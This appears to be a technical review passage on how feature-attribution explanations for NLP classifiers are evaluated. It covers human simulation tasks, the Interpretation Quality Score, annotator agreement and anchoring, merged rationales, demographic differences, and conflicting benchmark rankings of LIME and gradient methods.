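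| Method | Spot the worse classifier | Guess the predicted label | Guess the true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.02 / −0.11 | 0.06 / 0.07 | 0.05 / 0.01 |
| LIME | −0.02 / 0.03 | 0.69 / 0.70 | 0.02 / −0.02 |
| LRP, phrases | −0.07 / 0.12 | 0.26 / 0.44 | 0.08 / 0.17 |
| Grad-CAM-Text | 0.07 / −0.03 | 0.65 / 0.53 | 0.05 / 0.06 |

LIME is clearly the best at conveying the predicted label. It is no better than random words at helping people guess the true label. It beats random words at exposing the worse classifier only on the abstracts, and its score there is still close to zero. On the reviews, no method helped people spot the worse classifier, even though that classifier had an F1 of 0.81 and the better one had 0.90. Calling LIME the most interpretable method based on the middle column would mislead a developer who wants to use explanations to find a bad model.

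People's answers in the first task also reflected preferences that have little to do with the models. People tended to favour whichever classifier showed more fragments. Some told the researchers that they marked down fragments cut in odd places, such as one that ran across the end of a sentence.

Scores in the third task depend mostly on the predicted label shown on the screen. Someone who always accepts that label and always reports being unsure would score 0.5 on correctly classified texts, −0.5 on misclassified ones and 0 overall. On the reviews, random words scored 0.53 and −0.43, and LIME scored 0.50 and −0.45. The averages are therefore near zero even though people had a strong tendency to accept the classifier's label, which the explanations did little to change.

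A given score also means different things on the two datasets. Confident random guessing averages 0 on the reviews, which have two labels, but −0.33 on the abstracts, which have three, because two guesses in three are wrong. A score of 0.1 is therefore further above guessing on the abstracts than on the reviews.

### Guessing from the top words alone

Researchers can stop workers from relying on the full text by hiding the words outside the explanation. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing*, showed workers the top 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40 words of a text in their original positions and replaced every other word with a dot. The workers chose a label or answered "I don't know". The texts were 100 film reviews and 100 news items that BERT had classified correctly. Five workers judged each display, which counted as recognised if the true label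 got more votes than any other answer.

For each method, this gives five recognition rates, p₅ to p₄₀, and the score is their weighted sum:

score = Σ wₖ × pₖ, where wₖ = (average rate over all methods and all k) / (5 × average rate over all methods at k)

Displays that are harder to recognise therefore get more weight. On the film reviews, the weight falls from 0.24 for five words to 0.18 for forty. Because the weights depend on all the methods in the comparison, adding or removing a method changes the scores of the others.

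Integrated gradients came first on both datasets, with about 82 out of 100. LIME came last, with 39 on film reviews and 63 on news, slightly below random words (43 and 64). This is the reverse of its result in Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's second task, which also hid the text. The two studies used different classifiers and different LIME settings. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni ran LIME with 5,000 samples, while Lu and colleagues left every method at the default settings of a software library. Lu and colleagues suggest that several methods did badly because they score embeddings rather than words. The settings are also a plausible cause, because Nguyen found that LIME improves with more samples. The low score comes from one configuration of LIME, so it may not hold for the method in general.

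People sometimes recognised a text from fewer words but failed with more, which Lu and colleagues call a "flip". With integrated gradients, 28 of the 100 film reviews flipped. Workers recognised one negative review from its top 5 and top 10 words, which included "problem", but failed from 20 words onwards, perhaps because the display then included words such as "well". Different workers saw the shorter and longer displays, so some flips are probably due to chance. Still, the number of words shown affects this score much as the cut-off affects an overlap score.

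Lu and colleagues then repeated the experiment with texts that BERT had misclassified, where their scoring rule is hard to interpret. They counted a text as recognised if workers chose the true label, which BERT had not chosen. An explanation that conveyed BERT's mistake would therefore lead workers to the wrong label and score badly. Lu and colleagues take the low recognition rates as a sign that the methods exposed the errors. But they also say integrated gradients performed well because workers recognised 50% of the news items from its top five words, against 29% or less for the other methods, which contradicts the first reading by treating a high rate as success. Nguyen avoided this problem by scoring guesses against the classifier's output.

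### A language model as the guesser

The newest study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), replaces the human guessers with a model, GPT-5-mini. It tested explanations of three other chat models that answer questions about a passage. GPT-5-mini received a question, the chat model's answer and a second question about the same passage. It then predicted the chat model's answer to the second question, once without an explanation and once with one. The score is the gain in exactly correct predictions, over 1,204 pairs of questions. Subtracting the result without an explanation improves on the earlier studies, which compared methods with random words but did not test people with no explanation.

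An attribution method ranked the sentences and words of the passage, and a template turned the top-ranked sentence or word into a statement that the model had mainly relied on it. Naming the top sentence raised correct predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points, depending on the chat model. Naming the top word raised or lowered them by at most about one point. The chat models' own step-by-step reasoning gave the largest gains, 18 to 24 points.

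These gains may come largely from information about the passage. The prompts that Hong and Roth published include the questions and the answer but not the passage, so a quoted sentence may give the guesser information it needs for the second question. For Llama, one of the chat models, even a random sentence brought a gain of 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 for the top-ranked sentence. Llama's reasoning also helped GPT-5-mini predict the other two chat models' answers, by 18 points on average, compared with 24 for Llama's own answers, so most of that benefit can't be specific to how Llama works.

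The score also depends on the guesser. The gain from Llama's top sentence shrank from 16.9 to 3.9 points when DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini, and the two guessers made the same prediction in only 29% of cases. Hong and Roth leave open how closely such results match what people would do. Using a language model makes it practical to run the test on thousands of examples, but the result measures what an explanation conveys to that model.

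### The Interpretation Quality Score

Xie and colleagues call their weighted sum of three terms the Interpretation Quality Score (IQS):

IQS = α₁ × plausibility + α₂ × simplicity + α₃ × reproducibility

The three weights add up to 1. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so the total does too.

The plausibility term is the Jaccard overlap between the words that the explanation colours and the words that people think it should colour, averaged over the labels. The reproducibility term is 1/(L + 1), where L measures how far people's answers are from the model's output, so a perfect match gives 1. The simplicity term depends only on N, the number of words that the explanation treats as having any influence:

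simplicity = 1 / (ln(N − 9) + 1), or 1 if N is 9 or less

Xie and colleagues chose the 9 because of an old psychological finding that people can handle seven pieces of information at once, give or take two. Simplicity falls sharply just past ten words and then more slowly, from 1 for ten words to 0.59 for eleven, 0.48 for twelve and 0.29 for twenty. With equal weights, going from ten words to twelve lowers the IQS by 0.17, which is more than the 0.13 difference between the best and worst of the six methods that Xie and colleagues tested on film reviews. Limits on memory may not apply so strictly to a heatmap, since readers have the words in front of them. The simplicity term also counts a word with a barely visible tint the same as the most important word in the text.

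To test the score, Xie and colleagues explained the decisions of RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, on three tasks: labelling film reviews, rating how similar two sentences are, and deciding whether a paragraph answers a question. For each task, they used six methods to explain 50 texts, and three crowd workers assessed each explanation, giving 2,700 responses in total. With equal weights, the scores and ranks were as follows.

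| Method | Film reviews | Sentence similarity | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 0.753 (1st) | 0.712 (1st) | 0.617 (2nd) |
| DeepLIFT | 0.752 (2nd) | 0.711 (2nd) | 0.615 (4th) |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.750 (3rd) | 0.664 (3rd) | 0.620 (1st) |
| LIME | 0.640 (4th) | 0.645 (5th) | 0.592 (6th) |
| Integrated gradients | 0.627 (5th) | 0.541 (6th) | 0.595 (5th) |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.621 (6th) | 0.650 (4th) | 0.617 (3rd) |

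The first two methods are nearly tied on every task, but this is less informative than it looks because they tend to choose the same words. When Lu and colleagues compared the top 40 words each method chose in film reviews, input times gradient and DeepLIFT shared 87% of them, while LIME shared no more than 30% with any other method.

Although the terms are weighted equally, some affect the total more than others. On film reviews, plausibility's contribution to the total varies by 0.086 across methods and simplicity's by 0.070, but reproducibility's varies by only 0.019, so it can hardly change a method's rank. LIME ranks fourth, fifth and sixth on the three tasks, even though it has the best reproducibility term on two of them.

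Xie and colleagues showed workers the whole review and asked which sentiment it expressed, whereas Nguyen asked workers what the classifier had decided. Workers could answer Xie and colleagues' question by reading the review, without looking at the colours, which may explain why all six methods get similar reproducibility terms.

Xie and colleagues tried all 66 combinations of weights in steps of 0.1, from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 1), and reported the mean IQS for each method. These means equal the equal-weight scores to the fourth decimal, and would do so whatever the data. The three terms are treated alike in the grid, so each weight averages exactly 1/3, and because the IQS is a weighted sum, its mean over the grid is its value at those average weights. The means are therefore no evidence that the ranking is robust to changes in the weights.

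The standard deviations that Xie and colleagues print beside the means were not calculated over the 66 combinations either. For LIME on film reviews they report 0.133, which is the standard deviation of LIME's three terms before weighting. Over the 66 combinations it is 0.076.

A more useful check is to count how often each method comes first across the 66 combinations of weights. With the published terms for film reviews, Kernel SHAP and DeepLIFT each come first in about 25 combinations, input times gradient in about 13 and LIME in 3. Input times gradient, which is at the top of the table, is therefore the best choice for only about a fifth of the combinations. LIME comes first only if reproducibility has at least 0.9 of the weight. A user who cares mainly about one quality learns more from the three separate terms, which Xie and colleagues also publish, than from the total.

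### Judges anchored by the explanation

A more basic problem with the plausibility term is that workers corrected the coloured words instead of marking a clean copy. The reference is therefore the explanation plus their corrections, and a worker who corrects nothing gives the method a perfect overlap of 1. Suppose an explanation colours four words, and a worker marking a clean copy would have chosen only two of them. The overlap is 0.5 if the worker corrects the other two, but 1 if the worker leaves them.

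Each method also gets its own reference for the same text. If LIME colours "arc" and Kernel SHAP does not, a worker with no strong opinion about "arc" may leave it unchanged both times, and both methods get credit.

Psychologists use the term "anchoring" for this pull towards a value that people have already seen. Studies of annotation suggest that anchoring is a real risk, and that the risk grows when disagreeing takes more effort. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked tables of emissions that an AI system had already annotated. When they had to supply a correction for every annotation they marked as wrong, they made significantly fewer corrections and missed more errors. Xie and colleagues' workers were in a similar position, since every objection meant more work. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) examines the same problem in research on programs that label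 grammar, and warns that most evaluations of people's agreement in that field used procedures open to anchoring. It also cites evidence that anchoring affects experts, though less strongly.

Anchoring does not always stop people from disagreeing with a model. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students given a model's suggested labels still corrected many of its mistakes. Many of these mistakes were obvious to a human reader, such as an irrelevant tweet that the model had misjudged because of a single word. It is much less obvious whether "arc" should be coloured, so people have less reason to object to the colouring.

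This problem may have affected Xie and colleagues' results. All six methods got their highest plausibility scores on the task with questions and paragraphs, and for five of them this was also the task where the explanations coloured the most words. Workers may have tired of correcting long explanations, though there could be other causes. Having a second group of workers mark clean copies would have shown whether this was the reason.

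Ratings are open to the same influence. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how plausible an answer to an everyday question was. Some saw only the question and the answer, while others also saw a short argument written by a language model. The arguments added no new facts about the situation. On questions about social situations, an argument against the correct answer lowered its average rating by 1.4 points, and an argument for a wrong answer raised its rating by 0.5. An argument for the correct answer lowered its rating slightly, perhaps because arguing for something obvious made people doubt it. A heatmap is less explicit than a written argument and may sway people less. But the "human agreement" scale asks raters to compare a heatmap with the reasoning they would have used, after they have seen both the heatmap and the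 prediction.

In a guessing task, the explanation is supposed to influence people, and the researcher measures how far it moves their guesses towards the classifier's actual output. This reference output stays the same whichever explanation they see. In the plausibility term of the IQS, however, the explanation can change the reference as well as the score.

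## How far do people agree about which words matter?

People who mark the important words in a text without seeing an explanation cannot be influenced by it, but their marks still depend on who they are and what they think the task is. If two people mark very different words in the same post, a method that matches one person's marks will miss the other's, so its score will depend on whose marks are used as the reference.

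### Agreement beyond chance

The percentage of words on which two people made the same decision is a poor measure of agreement, because people leave most words unmarked. Posts in the hate-speech dataset *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) average 23 tokens, and people marked an average of about 5.5 tokens in the hateful and offensive ones. If two people each marked five words of a 23-word post and had none in common, they would still agree on the 13 words that both left unmarked, which is 57% of the post.

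Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the share of words on which the two people disagree, and Dₑ is the share on which they would disagree by chance. In the example, they made 46 decisions in total, ten of which were marks, so Dₑ, the probability that two decisions drawn at random differ, is (2 × 10 × 36)/(46 × 45) = 0.35. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than that. The measure also works for more than two annotators.

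| Words that both people marked | Same decision | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 57% | −0.25 |
| 1 of 5 | 65% | 0 |
| 3 of 5 | 83% | 0.50 |
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 1 |

Muscato and colleagues report an alpha of 0.49 for the marked words in HateXplain, so a typical pair of annotators agrees about as well as the pair in the third row. The alpha is 0.62 for HateBRXplain, a set of 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians that two experts annotated.

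Agreement about the labels is 0.42 for HateXplain and 0.75 for HateBRXplain, though Mathew and colleagues originally reported 0.46 for HateXplain. In HateXplain, workers marked words only in posts that the majority had already labelled hateful or offensive, and their task was to justify that label. This removed much of the disagreement about labels before the marking began, so the higher agreement about words doesn't necessarily mean that people agree more about words than about whether a post is hateful.

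Agreement between people also helps in judging how well explanation methods score. The average intersection over union (IoU) between two annotators' marks was 0.35 on HateXplain and 0.67 on HateBRXplain, judging by the order in which Muscato and colleagues list the datasets. An average IoU of 0.35 means an average token-F1 of at most 0.52. Mathew and colleagues got a token-F1 of 0.47 for LIME explanations of a BERT classifier on HateXplain, which is close to 0.52 though far below the maximum of 1. The comparison is rough because they scored LIME against merged marks rather than one person's.

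### Careless workers and different instructions

Some disagreement comes from people who do not do the task. In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, Chiang and Lee (2022) hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to mark the important words in 100 film-review sentences and 100 commonsense questions. A worker's approval rate is the share of their past tasks that employers accepted. Among workers with a rate above 80%, about 17% of the annotations of the questions had no marked words, although the instructions warned that such work would be rejected. Among workers with a rate above 95%, the figure was about 1.7%.

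A check for blank answers catches only the most obvious poor work. At every approval rate, some workers marked only the first word of a text or scattered their marks over words like "the" and "is". A few workers with the platform's "Master" qualification also did poor work. Chiang and Lee eventually chose workers by hand after a trial.

They then gave these workers different instructions for the same texts. The table shows four of the seven versions for film reviews. The last three columns give each method's agreement with people as Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two annotators, corrected for chance.

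| Instruction | Share of words marked | Integrated gradients | Saliency | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark words whose removal would lower your confidence in the sentiment | 21% | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Mark words critical for predicting the sentiment | 29% | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Mark words that support the sentiment | 36% | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Mark parts that support the sentiment (with examples of long phrases) | 45% | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.26 |

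Integrated gradients ranked first of the five methods Chiang and Lee tested under the removal instruction and third under the long-phrase instruction. The classifier and its attributions stayed the same, but the marks changed, and so did the number of top words Chiang and Lee kept from each explanation to match the length of the marks. A researcher could therefore make integrated gradients look better or worse than saliency by rewording one sentence of the instructions.

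An instruction might also favour a method whose calculation it resembles. Under the removal instruction, for example, people imagine removing words, which is how occlusion tests the classifier. Occlusion got its joint highest score with that instruction, but did much worse than the gradient methods.

On film reviews, workers agreed with each other most when given the removal instruction. Showing them example annotations changed what they marked but did not make them agree more. Most of these patterns did not hold for the commonsense questions, where workers agreed fairly well under any instruction. Chiang and Lee suggest that people's common sense varies less than their taste in films.

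Since the wording of the instructions and the recruitment of workers matter this much, anyone using a dataset needs to know both. Chiang and Lee looked for this information in ERASER, the collection used for many human agreement scores. For three of its seven datasets, they found who did the marking but not the detailed instructions. For the other four, they found the instructions but not the workers' qualifications.

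A team can also train its annotators to agree. *X-MuTeST* (2026), which presents a hate-speech dataset in several languages, reports agreement of 61–80% in the first rounds of marking. The team considered this too low and held more guidance sessions, after which the annotators marked the dataset again and agreed more. Part of the gain may come from annotators learning the team's convention, so readers who never attended the sessions may find different words convincing.

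### Merging the marks

Merging several people's marks into one reference can remove a sensible reading of the text. The table shows how this happens with the post about supporters of immigration, which three people marked and which we used earlier to illustrate majority, union and soft references.

| Words | Votes | Majority | Union | Soft rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| immigration, islamic, progressives, globalists | 3 | Yes | Yes | 1 |
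| illegal, liberal | 2 | Yes | Yes | 0.67 |
| culture, refugees, idiot | 1 | No | Yes | 0.33 |

All the words with one vote came from the second annotator, who was also the only one to label the post offensive rather than hate speech. "Idiot" is a plain insult, so it is a sensible reason for that label, but the majority vote removes it. The first annotator's marks get a token-F1 of 1 against the majority reference and the second's get only 0.71, though nothing suggests the second worked less carefully.

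The choice of reference also decides which of two explanations scores higher. Muscato and colleagues show the words that two classifiers relied on in this post, according to their attention weights. For the classifier trained on majority marks, these were exactly the six majority words, and for the one trained on soft rationales, they were all nine. Against the majority reference, the first classifier has a token-F1 score of 1 and the second 0.8. Against the union, the first has 0.8 and the second 1.

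A majority rule cannot settle a split between two people. HateBRXplain has only two annotators, and some posts in HateXplain have marks from only two. Muscato and colleagues keep words using a threshold of 0.5, and a word marked by one of two annotators scores exactly 0.5. For posts with two annotators, the "majority" is therefore every word that either person marked if the threshold includes 0.5, and only the words both marked if it doesn't.

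Researchers score explanations against different sets of words even on the same dataset. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) uses every word that at least one HateXplain annotator marked, while other work on that dataset uses only the words that a majority marked. Two papers can therefore both report token-F1 on HateXplain but measure it against different words.

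Soft rationales avoid the all-or-nothing decision but may involve other choices. Mathew and colleagues averaged the annotators' marks and passed the result through a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. With the standard softmax, a word that everyone marked gets only 2.7 times the weight of a word that no one marked, so they added a setting that sharpens the contrast and tuned it on part of the data.

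A soft rationale also carries more information when it draws on more people. Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, collected marks from ten people for each of 400 film reviews and newsgroup posts and gave every word a score from 0 to 1. They tested the benefit of graded scores only on images, where people's ratings of heatmaps correlated better with a graded reference (0.43) than with a plain outline of the object (0.27). This is weak evidence about text, because an outline is not a majority vote.

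### Majority against union in the scores

Muscato and colleagues tested on a larger scale how much the form of the marks matters. They trained BERT classifiers on HateXplain and Portuguese BERT classifiers on HateBRXplain, using majority marks, the union of the annotators' marks, randomly sampled words or soft rationales for different versions. The explanations were attention weights from classifiers trained on human marks, so the results may not carry over to LIME or integrated gradients applied to a classifier trained without them.

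They used two training methods. Masked rationale prediction (MRP) first trains the model to predict hidden marks, then trains it on the labels alone. Supervised rational attention (SRA) trains the model on the labels and marks together, directly training its attention weights to match the marks.

| Dataset and training method | IOU-F1, majority / union | AUPRC, majority / union |
|---|---|---|
| HateXplain, MRP | 0.141 / 0.495 | 0.745 / 0.239 |
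| HateXplain, SRA | 0.539 / 0.484 | 0.753 / 0.764 |
| HateBRXplain, MRP | 0.447 / 0.356 | 0.607 / 0.502 |
| HateBRXplain, SRA | 0.716 / 0.321 | 0.831 / 0.763 |

The first row shows the reversal described earlier, and no other row has one as large. On HateBRXplain, both metrics give better scores with majority marks. Nothing in MRP's second stage ties attention to the marks, which may be why its scores vary so much.

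The reversal could arise because IOU-F1 has a cut-off and AUPRC does not, but it could also arise because the two metrics use different references. According to the paper's appendix, IOU-F1 compares the explanation with a yes-or-no set of human-marked words, and AUPRC compares it with the soft rationale. The definition doesn't specify whether the yes-or-no set is the majority's or the union's. If Muscato and colleagues scored each version against the kind of marks it learned from, the union version was compared with a larger set of words, which could explain part of its higher IOU-F1.

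The appendix also gives a formula for IOU-F1 that is identical to the one for token-F1. The published scores almost certainly don't come from it, since the majority version in the first row has an IOU-F1 of 0.141 and a token-F1 of 0.504. The main text instead describes a pass mark of 50%, which fits the numbers better.

The highest IOU-F1 on HateXplain, 0.557, came from an SRA version trained on randomly sampled words, which is another reason for caution about this measure. If the sampling covered the whole post and not just the marked words, this classifier got the best score for agreement with people without learning which words they had marked. Its AUPRC, 0.681, was lower than the majority version's. Across all the versions on HateXplain, the correlation between IOU-F1 and AUPRC was 0.01, but this figure is rough because there were only about ten versions.

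### Whose marks, and marks about whom

Merging people's marks also hides any differences between social groups. Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, collected marks from 744 people in six groups defined by ethnicity (Black, Latino or White) and age (under 36 or over 37). The texts came from two sentiment datasets and a set of commonsense questions, and one person from each group annotated each text. Each person chose a label, then marked the words that supported it. Jakobsen and colleagues compared marks only on the 522 of 1,243 texts where all six groups chose the same label, to separate disagreement about words from disagreement about labels.

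The groups still marked different words. White annotators' marks were on average closest to everyone else's, and young Black annotators' marks were the furthest away on the sentiment datasets. Jakobsen and colleagues then explained the predictions of 16 models with layer-wise relevance propagation and with attention, and scored the explanations against each group's marks. On the sentiment datasets, the explanations generally matched older annotators better than younger ones of the same ethnicity, except among White annotators on one dataset. Across the 16 models, the average token-F1 was 0.29, and the average gap between the best-matched and worst-matched groups was 0.054, almost a fifth of that score.

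The gap between the highest and lowest groups is harder to interpret than the pattern, because even six groups formed at random would show some difference. Each group had only 26 to 50 people per dataset, so a few unusual annotators could shift its average. Having 16 models doesn't solve this, because Jakobsen and colleagues scored all of them against the same marks. On the commonsense questions, the differences between groups were small.

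*Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* also compares demographic groups, but these are the groups targeted by the posts in HateXplain, such as women, Muslims and refugees, rather than groups of annotators. It measures whether explanations match people's marks equally well in posts about each group. With BERT and integrated gradients, the AUPRC ranged from 0.47 for posts about refugees to 0.58 for posts about women. The paper reports this gap as 0.08, but it defines the gap as the highest value minus the lowest, which is 0.11 for these figures. With SHAP, the AUPRC was highest for posts about Arabs and lowest for posts about Jewish people.

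These differences may have causes other than the classifier reasoning worse about some groups. The share of words that people mark may differ between groups, which would change the AUPRC expected by chance. Some posts may also be easier to explain. In HateXplain, the three most commonly marked words appear in 47% of the offensive posts but 30% of the hateful ones, and Mathew and colleagues list women first among the targets of offensive posts. Averages are also less certain for groups with few posts, such as refugees.

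The study reduced the gap by changing how a RoBERTa classifier was trained. With training on labels alone, the gap was 0.058. Also training the classifier on the human marks lowered the gap to 0.052, while training it to discard information about the targeted group lowered it to 0.036. Doing both lowered it to 0.030. Matching people's marks better on average therefore did little to make the match more even across groups.

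### References written by language models

Collecting marks from people is slow and expensive, so some researchers ask a language model for them. Lu and Ma (2024), in *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, had GPT-4 rank every word of a text by its contribution to the label. They compared its rankings with one researcher's on 74 to 86 texts per test. The rank correlations were 0.71 and 0.77 for film-review sentences and 0.83 and 0.86 for spoken-style commands, such as a request to find an album.

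These correlations are high, but the texts averaged only seven to nine words, and only one researcher did the ranking, so we can't tell how far two people would have agreed. Lu and Ma also used GPT-4's choices for newsgroup posts, which were about three times as long, but the check did not cover these posts.

Short texts also inflate overlap with the reference. Lu and Ma report that the top four words according to Shapley values and LIME overlapped with GPT-4's top four by more than 60%. In a text of seven to nine words, two random sets of four words overlap by about half on average.

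In newer work, people verify words that a machine has already marked. In *Learning to Explain* (2026), a language model wrote the rationales and two people verified a subset of them. Their alpha was 0.84 for 195 film-review sentences and 0.64 for 51 sentences from a dataset about grammar. *LIME-LLM* (2026) describes the same procedure. Both papers compare these results with an alpha of 0.46 for HateXplain, which they present as agreement on rationales, but Mathew and colleagues reported that figure for labels. A more serious problem with the comparison is that the verifiers saw the same suggested words before judging them, so anchoring could have raised their agreement, while HateXplain's workers marked the posts themselves.

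Researchers could reasonably use machine-written references. A language model doesn't skip the task, as the worst workers in Chiang and Lee's study did, and it can apply the same instruction to thousands of texts. Current models are also far more capable than GPT-4 was. If researchers only need to find the obvious sentiment words in a short review, a model's marks may be as good as a crowd worker's.

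The objections to using a language model's marks have less to do with its ability than with what the marks represent. A human agreement score is supposed to reflect what people find sensible, and a model's marks are only a prediction of that. A single list from a model also contains no disagreement, so it cannot show that the second annotator in the immigration example read the text differently, or that young Black annotators mark different words. And if the classifier and the language model learned similar patterns from similar text, an explanation could match the reference because the two models share a bias.

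### Disagreement as information

People can mark different words without anyone being mistaken, though many researchers treat disagreement as a defect in the reference. Muscato and colleagues argue that disagreement about hate speech often reflects real differences in background and interpretation, and that a majority vote can exclude the judgements of people who notice subtle harm. In the commonsense questions, people can also disagree because more than one phrase supports the answer. Jakobsen and colleagues cite the question "Where would you find people standing in a line outside?", with the answer "bus depot". One person might mark "people standing" and another "a line outside".

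Words that only some people mark may also carry information about the label. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) compared the words that at least one HateXplain annotator marked with the words that every annotator marked. Models did better when the input included the disputed words.

But some disagreement is error. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), the paper on SRA, reports a check of HateXplain's labels. The paper's classifier disagreed with the label on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers reviewed these posts and judged 335 of them problematic, including posts labelled normal that contained derogatory language about a group. Because workers marked words only in posts labelled hateful or offensive, a post wrongly labelled normal has no marked words. The review did not cover posts where the classifier and the label agreed,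 so it cannot give an error rate for the whole dataset.

With only three annotators, it is hard to tell a minority reading from a mistake. Suppose each person has a 5% chance of marking a given irrelevant word by mistake. At least one of three people will mark it 14% of the time, so the union of their marks includes many such words. With ten people, at least three will mark it only about 1% of the time. A word with three votes out of ten is therefore much more likely to reflect a minority view, and a soft rationale can give it a weight of 0.3, whereas a majority vote would discard it.

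## Does the ranking of methods hold across models and datasets?

Like the annotators and their instructions, the classifier and the texts can change which explanation method ranks first, even if the same people mark every word. This matters because few teams collect marks for their own data. Someone who wants to explain a hate-speech filter may have to choose a method from a comparison that other researchers ran on film reviews with a different model.

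### Two benchmarks with different winners

Atanasova and colleagues compared six attribution methods on three types of classifier: BERT, a convolutional network (CNN), and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word and keeps a memory of what it has read. They used the sentence pairs of e-SNLI, film reviews, and tweets labelled by sentiment. For each classifier type and dataset, they trained five copies of the classifier and averaged the MAP. The table gives most of the results for BERT. "Norm" and "mean" are the two ways they reduced a token's list of numbers to one.

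| Method | Sentence pairs | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient, norm | 0.624 | 0.193 | 0.774 |
| Guided backpropagation, norm | 0.615 | 0.189 | 0.726 |
| Occlusion | 0.537 | 0.091 | 0.710 |
| Shapley values | 0.511 | 0.168 | 0.716 |
| LIME | 0.465 | 0.127 | 0.745 |
| Input times gradient, mean | 0.356 | 0.118 | 0.620 |
| Guided backpropagation, mean | 0.340 | 0.109 | 0.589 |
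| Random order | 0.297 | 0.079 | 0.573 |

With the norm, input times gradient agrees best with people on all three datasets. With the mean, it drops below LIME on all three and comes close to its scores on untrained BERT networks with random weights (0.280, 0.083 and 0.558). Saliency is an exception and scores almost the same either way. That would happen if the software took absolute values before averaging, because positive and negative entries then couldn't cancel out.

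Mersha and colleagues got a very different ranking five years later. They tested six methods on five BERT-family models, from TinyBERT, with 14.5 million weights, to DeBERTa, which they report as having 1.5 billion. Their texts were film reviews and the same collection of tweets. To provide the reference, three machine-learning experts annotated 100 texts from each dataset. The table gives all the film-review scores and, in the last column, the tweet scores for BERT-base.

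| Method | TinyBERT | BERT-base | BERT-large | XLM-R | DeBERTa | BERT-base, tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| SHAP | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| LRP | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Input times gradient | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Attention | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.18 |

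LIME ranks first in nine of the ten combinations of model and dataset, and third in the other, BERT-base on tweets. Input times gradient, which won the earlier benchmark, ranks last in four combinations and never higher than fourth.

### What could explain the conflict

The two papers' results are much less comparable than they look, although both used BERT-base, the tweet collection and a score called MAP.

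The film reviews come from different collections, although both papers label them "IMDB" in their tables. Those that Atanasova and colleagues used average 835 tokens. Mersha and colleagues used the larger IMDB collection, whose reviews average 231 tokens according to Firmawan and Darnoto's *Cross-Domain Faithfulness Evaluation of SHAP and Attention-Based Explanations in Transformer NLP Models*. BERT's input is limited to 512 tokens, which excludes the end of many of the longer reviews, so no explanation of BERT can pick out words that people marked there.

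The tweets come from the same collection, but the reference annotations differ. Atanasova and colleagues used the words already marked in the data, which make up about half of each tweet on average. Mersha and colleagues had their experts rank only the most important words.

Aggregation could explain the low position of input times gradient, but Mersha and colleagues do not report how they reduced each token's list of numbers to one. The two papers agree that LIME beats input times gradient on BERT if Mersha and colleagues took the mean or the sum, which give the same ranking, but contradict each other if they used the norm.

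Aggregation cannot explain why studies rank LIME and Shapley values differently, because neither method produces several numbers per token. On tweets with BERT-base, Atanasova and colleagues score LIME above Shapley values (0.745 against 0.716), while Mersha and colleagues score SHAP above LIME (0.57 against 0.47). On film reviews, each study's order is reversed. The settings may be responsible, since Nguyen found that LIME improves when it uses more altered copies of the text, and Mersha and colleagues do not say how many they used.

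The formulas also differ. Mersha and colleagues count a word only if the method gives it exactly the same rank as people did. Their score of 0.10 for input times gradient on tweets could hardly have come from ordinary average precision. If people mark ten of a tweet's twenty words, the lowest possible average precision is 0.33, which occurs when the method ranks all ten last. If they mark five, the lowest is 0.16.

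The strict rule may penalize gradient methods especially heavily. Suppose people rank five words in a tweet, and input times gradient puts the same five words in the same order but ranks the marker that ends the text above them. Every word is one place too low, so the strict score is 0, while ordinary average precision would be 0.71. LIME never ranks such markers because it removes whole words from the text. Kamp and colleagues found that saliency on ModernBERT often picked a token at the start of the string, so this kind of shift is a realistic risk. Mersha and colleagues do not say whether they removed the markers before ranking.

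LIME's highest score is hard to believe for the opposite reason. If the experts ranked five words per review, as in the paper's own example, any ranking with a mistake scores at most 0.8. To average 0.97 over 100 reviews, LIME would have to match the experts' five words in the same order in at least 85 of them. Two people would rarely agree so closely about a film review. The result would be easier to understand if the experts had seen LIME's explanations before ranking the words, but the paper does not describe what they saw. It also does not report how the three rankings were combined, how far the experts agreed, or which label the explanations were for. BERT's F1 on the tweets was only 0.78 in tests by Atanasova and colleagues, so explaining the predicted label instead of the correct one could change many explanations.

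*A Unified Framework with Novel Metrics for Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI* (Mersha, Yigezu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same experiment as the other paper, so it doesn't independently confirm LIME's lead. Both papers use the same models and datasets, and their human agreement scores for LIME, SHAP, LRP and attention are identical to the fourth decimal. The only new scores are for integrated gradients, which ranks last on BERT-base for both datasets, with 0.06 and 0.10, but rises to 0.37 and 0.41 on DeBERTa.

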